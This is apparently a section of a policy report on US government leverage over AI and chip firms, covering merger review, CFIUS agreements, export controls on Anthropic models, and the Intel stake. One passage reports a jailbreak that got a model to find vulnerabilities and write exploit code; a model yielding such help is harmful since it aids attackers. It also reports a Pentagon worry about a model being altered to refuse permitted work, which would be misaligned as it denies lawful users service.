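The natural response is to let officials review important AI deals for security risks, whatever the buyer's nationality. The main argument is consistency. If the United States would be worse off because Broadcom cut Qualcomm's research, the same cuts by an American owner would do just as much harm. An American buyer can also have careless security, or depend so much on sales to China that it gives in to pressure from Beijing. Defence offers a limited precedent, since the Pentagon gives the competition agencies its views on mergers between its major suppliers.

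The consistency argument is weaker for leaks. American courts and export officials have authority over an American company, and its owners usually don't answer to a foreign government, whereas the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems reported to Beijing. A domestic review would therefore add most when the fear is that a buyer will neglect research or control supply. In those cases, officials also have to guess what the buyer will do years from now.

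The most serious objection is that officials could use review to bargain for political concessions. "National security" can mean almost anything, and a company with $13 billion waiting on an official's approval will accept many conditions. In 2025 the media company Skydance needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval, under a broad "public interest" test, to buy Paramount, another American company. It got approval after promising to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Weeks earlier, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit President Trump had brought against it.

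President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump reopened the CFIUS review and allowed the purchase under an agreement that gave the government rights in U.S. Steel, although the facts about steel had hardly changed.

Such bargaining is clearly possible with Nvidia, since Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares and he took Huang on a diplomatic trip to China. NDTV found no sign that Trump has been involved in the Justice Department's investigation, but a new security review modelled on CFIUS would give him the final decision.

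Another objection is that reviewing American buyers as well would make start-ups harder to sell. Foreign-investment screening already reduces the number of bidders, leaving American companies. If they also faced months of uncertainty, founders would have nowhere else to sell. A general review could also easily overwhelm the officials who ran it, since American companies file roughly 2,000 merger notices a year, while CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025.

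A narrow written test would help with both problems. It could require officials to show that the target holds something on a published list, such as leading accelerator designs or unpublished frontier weights, that the deal gives the buyer a specific new ability to do harm, and that no existing law can address that harm. A leveraged purchase of a leading chip designer would clearly be reviewed under that test. Mesh probably would not be, because its optical links would not be on the list, and Hugging Face might not be, because most of its models are already public.

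Deadlines matter because delay can end a deal without officials having to justify blocking it. CFIUS has deadlines, but refiling restarts them, and a company that wants approval can't realistically refuse to refile. A domestic review would need a limit on refiling and a rule that the deal goes ahead if officials miss the deadline.

Courts could also act as a check. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated the rights of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, by ordering it to sell its wind farms without showing it the unclassified evidence or letting it respond. The court did not review the President's judgement about security. For a domestic deal, Congress could go further and let judges decide whether the evidence meets the written test, with access to classified material if necessary. Congress could also forbid officials to accept anything unrelated to the risk in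 return for approval, which would have ruled out most of what Skydance offered.

A review with these limits seems defensible, but only if it covers licences and mass hiring as well as mergers. Otherwise lawyers would restructure mergers as deals like Groq's. Covering every licence would catch thousands of ordinary contracts, so Congress would have to define which combination triggers review, perhaps a licence to listed technology plus the hiring of a large share of the team that built it. Companies would then avoid review by hiring just under that share.

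## What conditions can a government impose without owning shares?

A government can set conditions whenever a company needs something from it, such as clearance for a deal, an export licence or a contract. Since 2025 the US government has used all three to get promises from companies that make steel, chips and AI models. Some of these promises are backed by auditors and heavy fines. At the other extreme, OpenAI held back a model in June 2026 because officials asked it to.

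| Instrument | Where the government's power comes from | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation agreement | CFIUS's authority over a foreign investment | Government monitors and outside auditors | A fine as large as the deal itself |
| Rules for foreign-owned contractors | The company's clearance for classified work | A Pentagon security agency | The clearance, and the contracts that need it |
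| Golden share | The company's charter | Whoever holds the share | A court order against the decision |
| Export control | The power to license exports | The Commerce Department | Fines, prison, a ban on exporting |
| Revenue share | The power to refuse a licence | Customs, in the 25% scheme | The right to sell |
| Exclusion from procurement | The government's choice of suppliers | The department that buys | Contracts, and some private customers |

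### Mitigation agreements

CFIUS can use a mitigation agreement only to address a risk that the foreign investment creates, not to correct poor security unrelated to the deal.

The foreign state fund in the earlier example buys 4% of a frontier developer and sends an observer to board meetings. An agreement with the government might require the observer to leave the room when directors discuss training methods. It might also require the developer to keep the model weights on servers in the United States and let only US citizens handle them. A security officer approved by the government would vet everything the fund receives and report problems directly to officials. An outside auditor, paid by the developer, would check the access records every year. For a larger stake, CFIUS might also want an approved director on the board. CFIUS's annual reports describe all these kinds of conditions.

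Citizen-only access would be a heavy burden for a frontier developer because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. The other terms are much less burdensome, and they address the specific ways this investor could obtain information.

The best-known penalty case concerns T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. In August 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty, its largest up to then. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said that the data, which came from a small number of law-enforcement requests, never left the law-enforcement community.

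T-Mobile's revenue in 2023 was $78.6 billion, so the fine equaled less than seven hours of revenue. CFIUS can now impose much larger fines. Since December 2024, the maximum for breaking an agreement has been $5 million per violation, the value of the deal, or the value of the party's interest in the American company, whichever is greatest. A fund that paid $10 billion for its stake could in theory face a $10 billion fine. CFIUS can also seek a court order or require the company to file all its covered deals for the next five years.

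These agreements can last indefinitely, which the Trump administration dislikes. Its America First Investment Policy calls for specific actions that a company can complete within a set time. Such actions suit a risk like a suspect piece of equipment, which the company can remove, but they are a poor fit for model weights because a developer has to control access to the weights for as long as they are worth stealing.

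### Foreign-owned companies with classified work

A company that handles classified information needs a facility clearance, and the Pentagon won't grant one to a company under foreign ownership, control or influence unless the company limits what the foreign owner can do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides what limits are enough, and it requires stricter ones when the owner has more power.

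| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board records that the owner will have no access to classified information |
| Minority stake with a board seat | Security control agreement | Adds at least one cleared American director with no earlier ties to the company |
| Control | Special security agreement | Such outside directors outnumber the owner's, and the most sensitive secrets may need separate approval |
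| Control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans cast nearly all the owner's votes |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner still collects the profits. It keeps a say over a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the company, but the proxy holders run the business and the owner can't tell them how. Visits and phone calls between the company and its owner may need advance approval.

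These rules are stricter than most CFIUS agreements, and they are easier to enforce because a company that loses its clearance loses its classified contracts. They could apply to a frontier developer with classified contracts and a large foreign shareholder. But they are designed to protect government secrets, and a commercial model's weights are usually not classified. The rules protect those weights only if the company happens to store them under the same safeguards as its classified work. A developer that does no classified work has no clearance, so the government can't threaten to revoke it.

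### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel in June 2025, after signing a mitigation agreement and giving the US government a golden share. (European governments had used similar shares in privatised companies for decades.) The share pays no dividend. According to the two companies' joint announcement, it lets the government appoint one independent director, and US Steel needs consent to do any of the following:

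- reduce the investment promised in the agreement, about $11 billion by 2028
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home out of the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business
- take certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, on trade, on labour and on buying materials abroad.

The charter names Donald Trump as the holder of the power of consent while he is President. The power then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

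In September 2025, three months after its sale to a Japanese owner closed, US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there, though it planned to keep paying them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive the administration would use its rights to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. Officials were now deciding whether a single mill should keep running. This had a lot to do with jobs in Illinois, but not obviously much to do with the security risk of a Japanese owner.

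Nothing on the published list concerns secrets. An equivalent for a chip designer or a frontier developer would need different clauses, perhaps along these lines:

1. The company needs consent to sell, exclusively license or pledge as security any design, source code or training method on an agreed list. A non-exclusive licence needs consent too if the licensee also hires more than a fifth of the team that built the technology.
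2. The company needs consent to place a usable copy of an unpublished frontier model's weights outside the United States, or to give one to another company. Publishing the weights counts as a transfer. Answering customers' queries over the internet does not.
3. Nobody, whatever their nationality, may acquire a quarter of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or the main laboratory without consent.
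4. The government has 30 days to refuse, in writing and on security grounds only. If it does not answer in time, the company may go ahead.

The clause on weights would interfere with ordinary business. A developer that runs its model in a Dublin data centre to give European customers quick answers has to keep a copy of the weights there. The government would need to give standing consent for data centres that meet a security standard, and most of the work would be in writing that standard. The first clause covers sales and licences of chip designs because a veto on moving designs abroad would stop production, since Nvidia has to send its layouts to TSMC in Taiwan.

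A golden share also gives its holder only a veto. The holder can stop a company from selling its laboratory but can't make it install better locks or keep its best engineers. The government got its golden share in US Steel because the President could otherwise have blocked Nippon Steel's purchase. An American company with no foreign buyer wouldn't have that reason to grant one.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

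A government can impose export controls without a deal, as Anthropic found in June 2026. On 9 June the company released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring licences for foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known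 American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm also warned Anthropic's customers that they might have to check for indirect use, for example by a foreign employee whose coding software sends requests to the model.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government thought the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic gives a very different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledges that the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But it says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

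If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already download from China. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the Amazon report. There is better evidence that the most capable models, without safeguards, help attackers more than downloadable Chinese models do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test by British and American government institutes on 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3, the next Chinese model in the series, never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws. This supports restrictions on Mythos 5 more than on Fable 5, whose safeguards, according to Anthropic, had failed only on routine work.

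The government eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day.

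In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government when it sees malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving officials early access to models that matter for national security and assigning staff and computing power to help test them. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

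The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This arrangement is much like a mitigation agreement, though nobody had bought any of Anthropic's shares. It has no outside auditor or scale of fines, and the penalty for a breach would be another shutdown.

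### Was the June order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach roughly $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is larger.

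Mayer Brown finds several weaknesses in the order. The most serious is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. A customer who sends Claude a question gets an answer but no copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

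The order was also much broader than the provision behind it, which concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The order required a licence for every foreigner in the world, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The government then lifted the controls, which may well have left the court with little to decide, so the same legal questions could arise again if the government sends another letter.

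### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, but the government did not send the company a letter of this kind. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

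OpenAI complied with the government's request on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. The request had no binding legal basis. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to build a voluntary system in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models, but the system didn't exist yet.

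OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited release as a short-term step and the best route to a wider one. The company objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because that would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The delay was short, and the German broadcaster DW reported that by early July the model was heading for a public launch.

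OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but two weeks earlier the government had shut down its main rival's best models. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that shutdown, so the threat of a similar one may not have been decisive.

Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan described the two episodes together as an informal licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. The request to OpenAI is arguably more worrying in this respect, because a customer could challenge the Anthropic order in court, but it is hard to see what anyone could have asked a judge to overturn in OpenAI's case. However, the request let OpenAI launch with some customers, while Anthropic's customers had no access for two weeks.

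### Weights come off the control list

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and with it the export-control entry for advanced model weights, 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

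The repeal also affects CFIUS screening, because whether an investor must file depends largely on the export control lists. The state fund in the earlier example could now take its observer seat without notifying CFIUS, unless the developer makes something else that is listed. The repeal has therefore probably weakened investor screening, though there is no sign that anyone intended this.

Controls on chips became tighter. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the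 threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using a year ago. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if the data centre starts serving such customers.

This is legally more cautious than the June letter to Anthropic. The licence requirement covers the chips, which are plainly exports when they leave the country, and the data centre's customers only determine whether a licence is needed.

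The rule also affects chip designers through the factories that make their products. A factory may need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. Holland & Knight notes that designers in some countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

### A share of the revenue from China

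In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The chips were Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which are weaker than the companies' best products. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

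There are two main legal objections to charging companies for export licences. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state, and the Supreme Court applied that ban strictly in 1996, when it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, so the money is neither a tax nor a fee. That argument is weak when companies that refuse would lose the market. But the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences, so they may choose not to.

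Nvidia said in its August 2025 quarterly filing that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment under the 15% deal, and warned that such an arrangement could expose the company to lawsuits.

In January 2026 the administration found a different way to collect the 25%, by putting a tariff on certain advanced chips under a law on imports and national security. H200s made in Taiwan have to come to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government collects the tariff when they enter. Formally this is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it falls largely on chips that are about to leave again, and a court could decide that it is in substance an export duty.

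The payment does not improve security, since an H200 is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory after Nvidia has paid 25% on it. The protection in the January rules comes from other conditions, including checks on buyers and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Officials could have imposed these conditions without taking any money. The money also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, which conflicts with the purpose of a system for refusing them.

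### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and then wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and bars defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

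Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. The ruling still allows other federal agencies to buy from Anthropic. The company said it was considering further review.

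A military buyer has a legitimate interest in software that won't stop working because the supplier objects to a mission, but it could meet that interest by buying from someone else. The designation went further and put pressure on Anthropic's private customers, since a defence contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of one part of its business.

### Which conditions protect designs and weights?

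Mitigation agreements come closest to protecting a company's secrets, because they can specify who may open which files and fund someone to check compliance. The rules for classified contractors are stricter but cover a narrower set of secrets. A golden share with the right clauses would let the government block a sale, which matters for a chip designer whose value lies in its designs and team. It would not prevent theft or keep an engineer from resigning.

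Export controls apply even to companies that have no foreign investor and no government contract, and they can cover what a foreign employee sees inside an American laboratory. The June order, however, did more to protect the world's software from attacks made with Anthropic's model than to keep the model from Anthropic's rivals. Someone who asks Claude for an exploit can do harm with the answer but does not obtain the weights. A rival can copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers, but this falls well short of having the original.

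The revenue shares only raise money. The supply-chain designation gives the Pentagon leverage over how a developer restricts its own product, but it doesn't add protection for the technology. Procurement could add it, because a department that buys AI models can require good security in the contract and pay for it in the price.

None of these instruments generally requires an American-owned developer with no classified work to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service. Export law forbids the developer to send controlled technology to China, but weak security against theft breaks no general rule. Anthropic's June 2026 commitments cover testing, jailbreaks and misuse, but its published list has no standard for protecting the weights. Congress could set one directly and enforce it with inspections and fines, without a deal, shares or a contract.

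## What did the US government get for its stake in Intel?

In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in Intel, which designs and makes chips. The shares gave the department a claim on Intel's future value but almost no say in running the company. The department paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. It also dropped most of the conditions on that money. The stake has since made a large paper profit, but it has done very little to protect Intel's designs.

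### Grants turned into shares

Intel had won two awards under President Biden. A November 2024 funding agreement promised it up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, to be paid as the projects reached milestones. Intel had received $2.2 billion of this by the end of June 2025, according to an Intel shareholder's lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). The other award was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. Under the August 2025 deal, the unpaid money became payment for Intel shares, according to Intel's filing on the agreement that month.

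| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When Commerce gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining factory grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | At closing, on 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | From escrow, as Intel receives the money |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |

The $20.47 a share that Intel (2025) announced is therefore an average of two agreed prices, both below the market price. Fortune (2025) put Intel's market value at about $108 billion, which works out to roughly $24.70 a share. At that price the department's shares were worth $10.7 billion, nearly $2 billion more than the money it was releasing. They amounted to 9.9% of Intel's shares before the deal, or about 9% of the total including the new ones.

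President Trump says the government paid nothing, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. Which description is more accurate depends on how much of the money Intel would have received anyway. Intel had already earned $850 million that the government had not yet paid. The rest of the factory money depended on Intel meeting further milestones and on the administration, which had hinted it might withhold grants, agreeing to pay.

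The deal paid Intel early, with no more milestones to meet. Even if Intel expected to lose all the unpaid money by refusing, it sold its shares for about 17% less than the market price. If it expected to get half the money anyway, it gave up $10.7 billion in shares for an extra $4.4 billion.

Unlike a sale of shares, a grant also lowers a company's cost of building in America. The technology think tank ITIF, in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), pointed out that Congress had set aside $39 billion in grants to close the gap between the cost of making chips in America and elsewhere. If a factory costs $10 billion in Ohio and $7 billion in Asia, a $3 billion grant makes the two equally attractive. Selling $3 billion of new shares raises the same cash, but the owners give up part of their company to get it, and the Ohio factory still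 costs them $3 billion more.

The government took a stake in Intel, the chipmaker least able to refuse, but gave other chipmakers easier terms. An official said that companies raising their American investment, such as TSMC and Micron, would not have to offer equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Won’t Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025).

A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow until Intel gets the money, and the terms give the department a financial incentive not to pay when Intel's share price is below $40. If some of the money never arrives, for whatever reason, the department eventually receives half of the corresponding shares for free and Intel cancels the other half. For example, $1 billion of payments corresponds to 50 million shares. At $24.70 a share, the department would have gained $235 million by paying, but by not paying it would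 have got 25 million shares worth about $618 million. The government also wants the chips, which gives it a reason to pay, but these terms would give Intel little reassurance if a later administration lost interest in the programme.

### What the shares let the department do

| Right | What Commerce has |
|---|---|
| Profit | The same claim per share as other owners; no sales in the first year, and only broad offerings to many investors after that |
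| Vote | A vote that must follow the board's recommendation, with some exceptions |
| Information | No board seat and no special access |
| Veto | None |

The department may vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement, undo the deal or damage Intel's relationship with the government. On nearly everything else, its votes support the existing directors. If holders of three-quarters of all shares vote, including the government with its 9%, a proposal that the board opposes needs about 57% of the other votes to pass.

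Paisner argues that the directors took this voting power for themselves when they could have issued non-voting shares. He has a point. Many shareholders would probably have disliked letting political appointees vote as they pleased, but non-voting shares would have prevented that without protecting the board.

The department also holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares, nearly 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel no longer owns at least 51% of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and other companies. The warrants expire in August 2030.

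The warrants are meant to discourage Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would let the government buy shares cheaply at the other owners' expense. The size of this penalty depends on the share price. At $24.70, using the warrants would have earned the department about $1.1 billion. At $62.54, the price on 1 December 2026, it would earn about $10.2 billion, and below $20 it would earn nothing. Intel is most likely to consider selling the factories when they are losing money and its share price is low, which is when the warrants would deter it least. It can also sell up to 49% of the foundry business without triggering them.

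### The conditions that went, and the few that stayed

Five days after signing, Intel and the department rewrote the 2024 funding agreement. According to Intel's filing on the closing, they removed the remaining milestones, most workforce rules, and a requirement that Intel share any cash flow above a set level from each project.

Under the old agreement, the Commerce Department could withhold money or terminate part of the award if Intel missed a project's final deadline. In July 2025, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company was slowing construction in Ohio. A month later, the department gave up its main financial penalty for delays. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, notes that it also gave up the repayment and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. A September 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary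 Howard Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, objected that the stake came without conditions or safeguards.

A few CHIPS Act conditions remain. Intel cannot expand chip production in certain foreign countries, and it faces limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. It also cannot transfer control of the company to prohibited buyers or spend the grant money on dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaks these rules, the department may be able to recover some or all of the money.

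Of the deal's terms, the limits on licensing and joint research come closest to protecting chip designs. They could stop Intel from developing a processor with a restricted Chinese company. But they set no standard for guarding design files, and they would not stop Intel from selling its design business to an American firm that then closed the laboratory. The warrants do not protect the design business either, because they concern only the foundry. The licensing limits were already in the grant agreement, so the government did not need shares to get them.

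The deal does more for the supply of chips. Under Secure Enclave, the government still pays Intel to make chips for it on the programme's own terms, and the warrants give Intel some reason to keep its factories. But the old milestones may have helped supply more, because they tied funding to finished buildings.

The published terms don't require Intel to keep up its research spending, the issue over which CFIUS opposed Broadcom. The ban on using grant money for buybacks is a weak substitute, because Intel can spend the grant on a factory it would have built anyway and use the cash this frees for something else. The stake also doesn't give the public a check on Intel's management, since the government has promised to vote with the board.

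### From $10.7 billion to $61.7 billion and back to $27.1 billion

The newest figure and the peak come from a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The October figure is from a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | about $24.70 | $10.7 billion |
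| 30 June 2026 | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| Late July 2026 | about $97 | $42 billion |
| Late October 2026 | about $95 | $41 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion |

These values include any shares still in escrow, which the department has not yet paid for. Subtracting the full $8.9 billion leaves a paper gain of about $18.2 billion on 1 December. If Intel would have received all the grants without giving up a stake, the whole $27.1 billion counts as a gain for the government and a loss to Intel's other shareholders.

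It is much harder to say how much of the rise the stake caused. The holding lost $34.6 billion in value between June and December 2026, and I know of no change in its terms that could explain the loss. Most of the change in value, up and down, presumably came from investors' views of Intel and of chip companies in general.

Even in the first weeks, the effect of the government deal is hard to separate from that of other investments. Intel (2025) announced a $2 billion investment by SoftBank on 18 August, four days before the government deal, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. A researcher could compare Intel's share price with those of similar companies in the days around each announcement, but this works best when the news is a surprise, and investors had known for days that the administration wanted a stake.

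The right comparison is also with how Intel would have done if it had received the same money as grants, rather than no money. Government ownership may have added something beyond the cash, perhaps by persuading customers that Washington would not let Intel fail, but nobody can determine that effect from the share price.

### How Intel's board came to agree

On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Tan resign, the day after a senator released a letter about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Tan met him at the White House four days later. Trump has since said that he told Tan the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan said he would consider it.

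On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's chief financial officer. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, summarising a report in WIRED). He accepted that the board could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers, according to the unsealed board materials (Primack 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

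The board met on 20 August and recorded that the proposed terms were not attractive in their current form, but it approved a deal two days later.

These records are fairly strong evidence of pressure, because Intel's own people wrote them for its directors before anyone had sued. But the public has seen only extracts, and the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request.

Paisner sued in March 2026 on Intel's behalf. He claims that the directors gave in to extortion, wasted the company's assets and failed to consider alternatives. He also objects that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work. Intel's lawyers answer that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

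According to the Los Angeles Times, the department's term sheet of 20 August asked for warrants over a further 9.9% of the company, about twice what Intel finally granted. If that figure is right, Intel got the demand reduced, which may count in its favor.

Even if the threats were exactly as Paisner describes, the directors also have a plausible defence, though it would hardly excuse the government. Intel lost $19 billion in 2024 and needed cash, and a hostile administration could have cost its shareholders more than the 9% stake did.

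### Did the department have the power to take shares?

The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees but does not mention taking shares in the companies that receive them. Paisner argues that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a public company, and that the Intel contract is therefore void whether or not its terms were fair.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the department replies that the Act lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary", including payments whose form the Act leaves open. On this reading, shares are one form of payment. The 2024 agreement gives this reading some support, because it already entitled the government to part of the cash from successful projects. If Commerce could take a share of a factory's earnings, taking a share of the company might seem different only in degree.

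I think the case against is stronger. When Congress has wanted officials to buy shares, it has generally said so. It did so in 2008 for the bank rescue and in 2018 for the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad. Roytburg reports that, of the four agencies now holding stakes, only the corporation has clear authority to own equity. The word "necessary" is also a problem for the department, which had been paying Intel for months without taking shares.

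Other deals rely on other laws, such as the Defense Production Act. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, earlier administrations used these laws to provide subsidies, grants and loans without taking ownership stakes. The commentary calls the change "potentially illegal".

When Intel signed the deal, it warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable", and that Commerce was the only agency that had promised not to challenge it. Intel also warned that foreign governments might treat the company differently with the US government as a large shareholder. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of its revenue in 2024.

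Paisner filed his suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The department moved it to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). On 21 May, Intel and the department asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, as the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows. The hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

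At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid case. A ruling may therefore leave open what Shapiro meant by his warning. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf also normally has to ask the board to act first. Paisner didn't, saying the directors were too compromised to consider a request. If the judge disagrees, the case could end without a decision on whether the stake is legal.

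Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares and warrants, but his complaint does not propose that Intel return the $5.7 billion it received at closing. If he wins, the department would presumably ask Intel to return the money or meet the old milestones, and a court would have to decide what Intel owes under an agreement that both sides have since rewritten.

### Why nobody agrees on the number of stakes

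Intel is by far the largest holding in a portfolio that has grown quickly. The Mint article counts 43 announced deals since the start of Trump's second term. Fourteen are in chips, including $150 million for xLight, which makes lasers for chip production. At least 16 are in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Nine more companies work on quantum computing, including IBM, to which the government has committed $1 billion.

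Other published counts are 40 or 41, and Roytburg reported 30 in July 2026. Timing explains some of the gap, since the administration announced four deals in a single week in October. Different definitions probably explain much of the rest. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies, while Mint counted 43 deals, including warrants that the government may never use. Roytburg's figures for the separate agencies add up to 32 rather than 30, perhaps because two agencies sometimes take part in the same deal.

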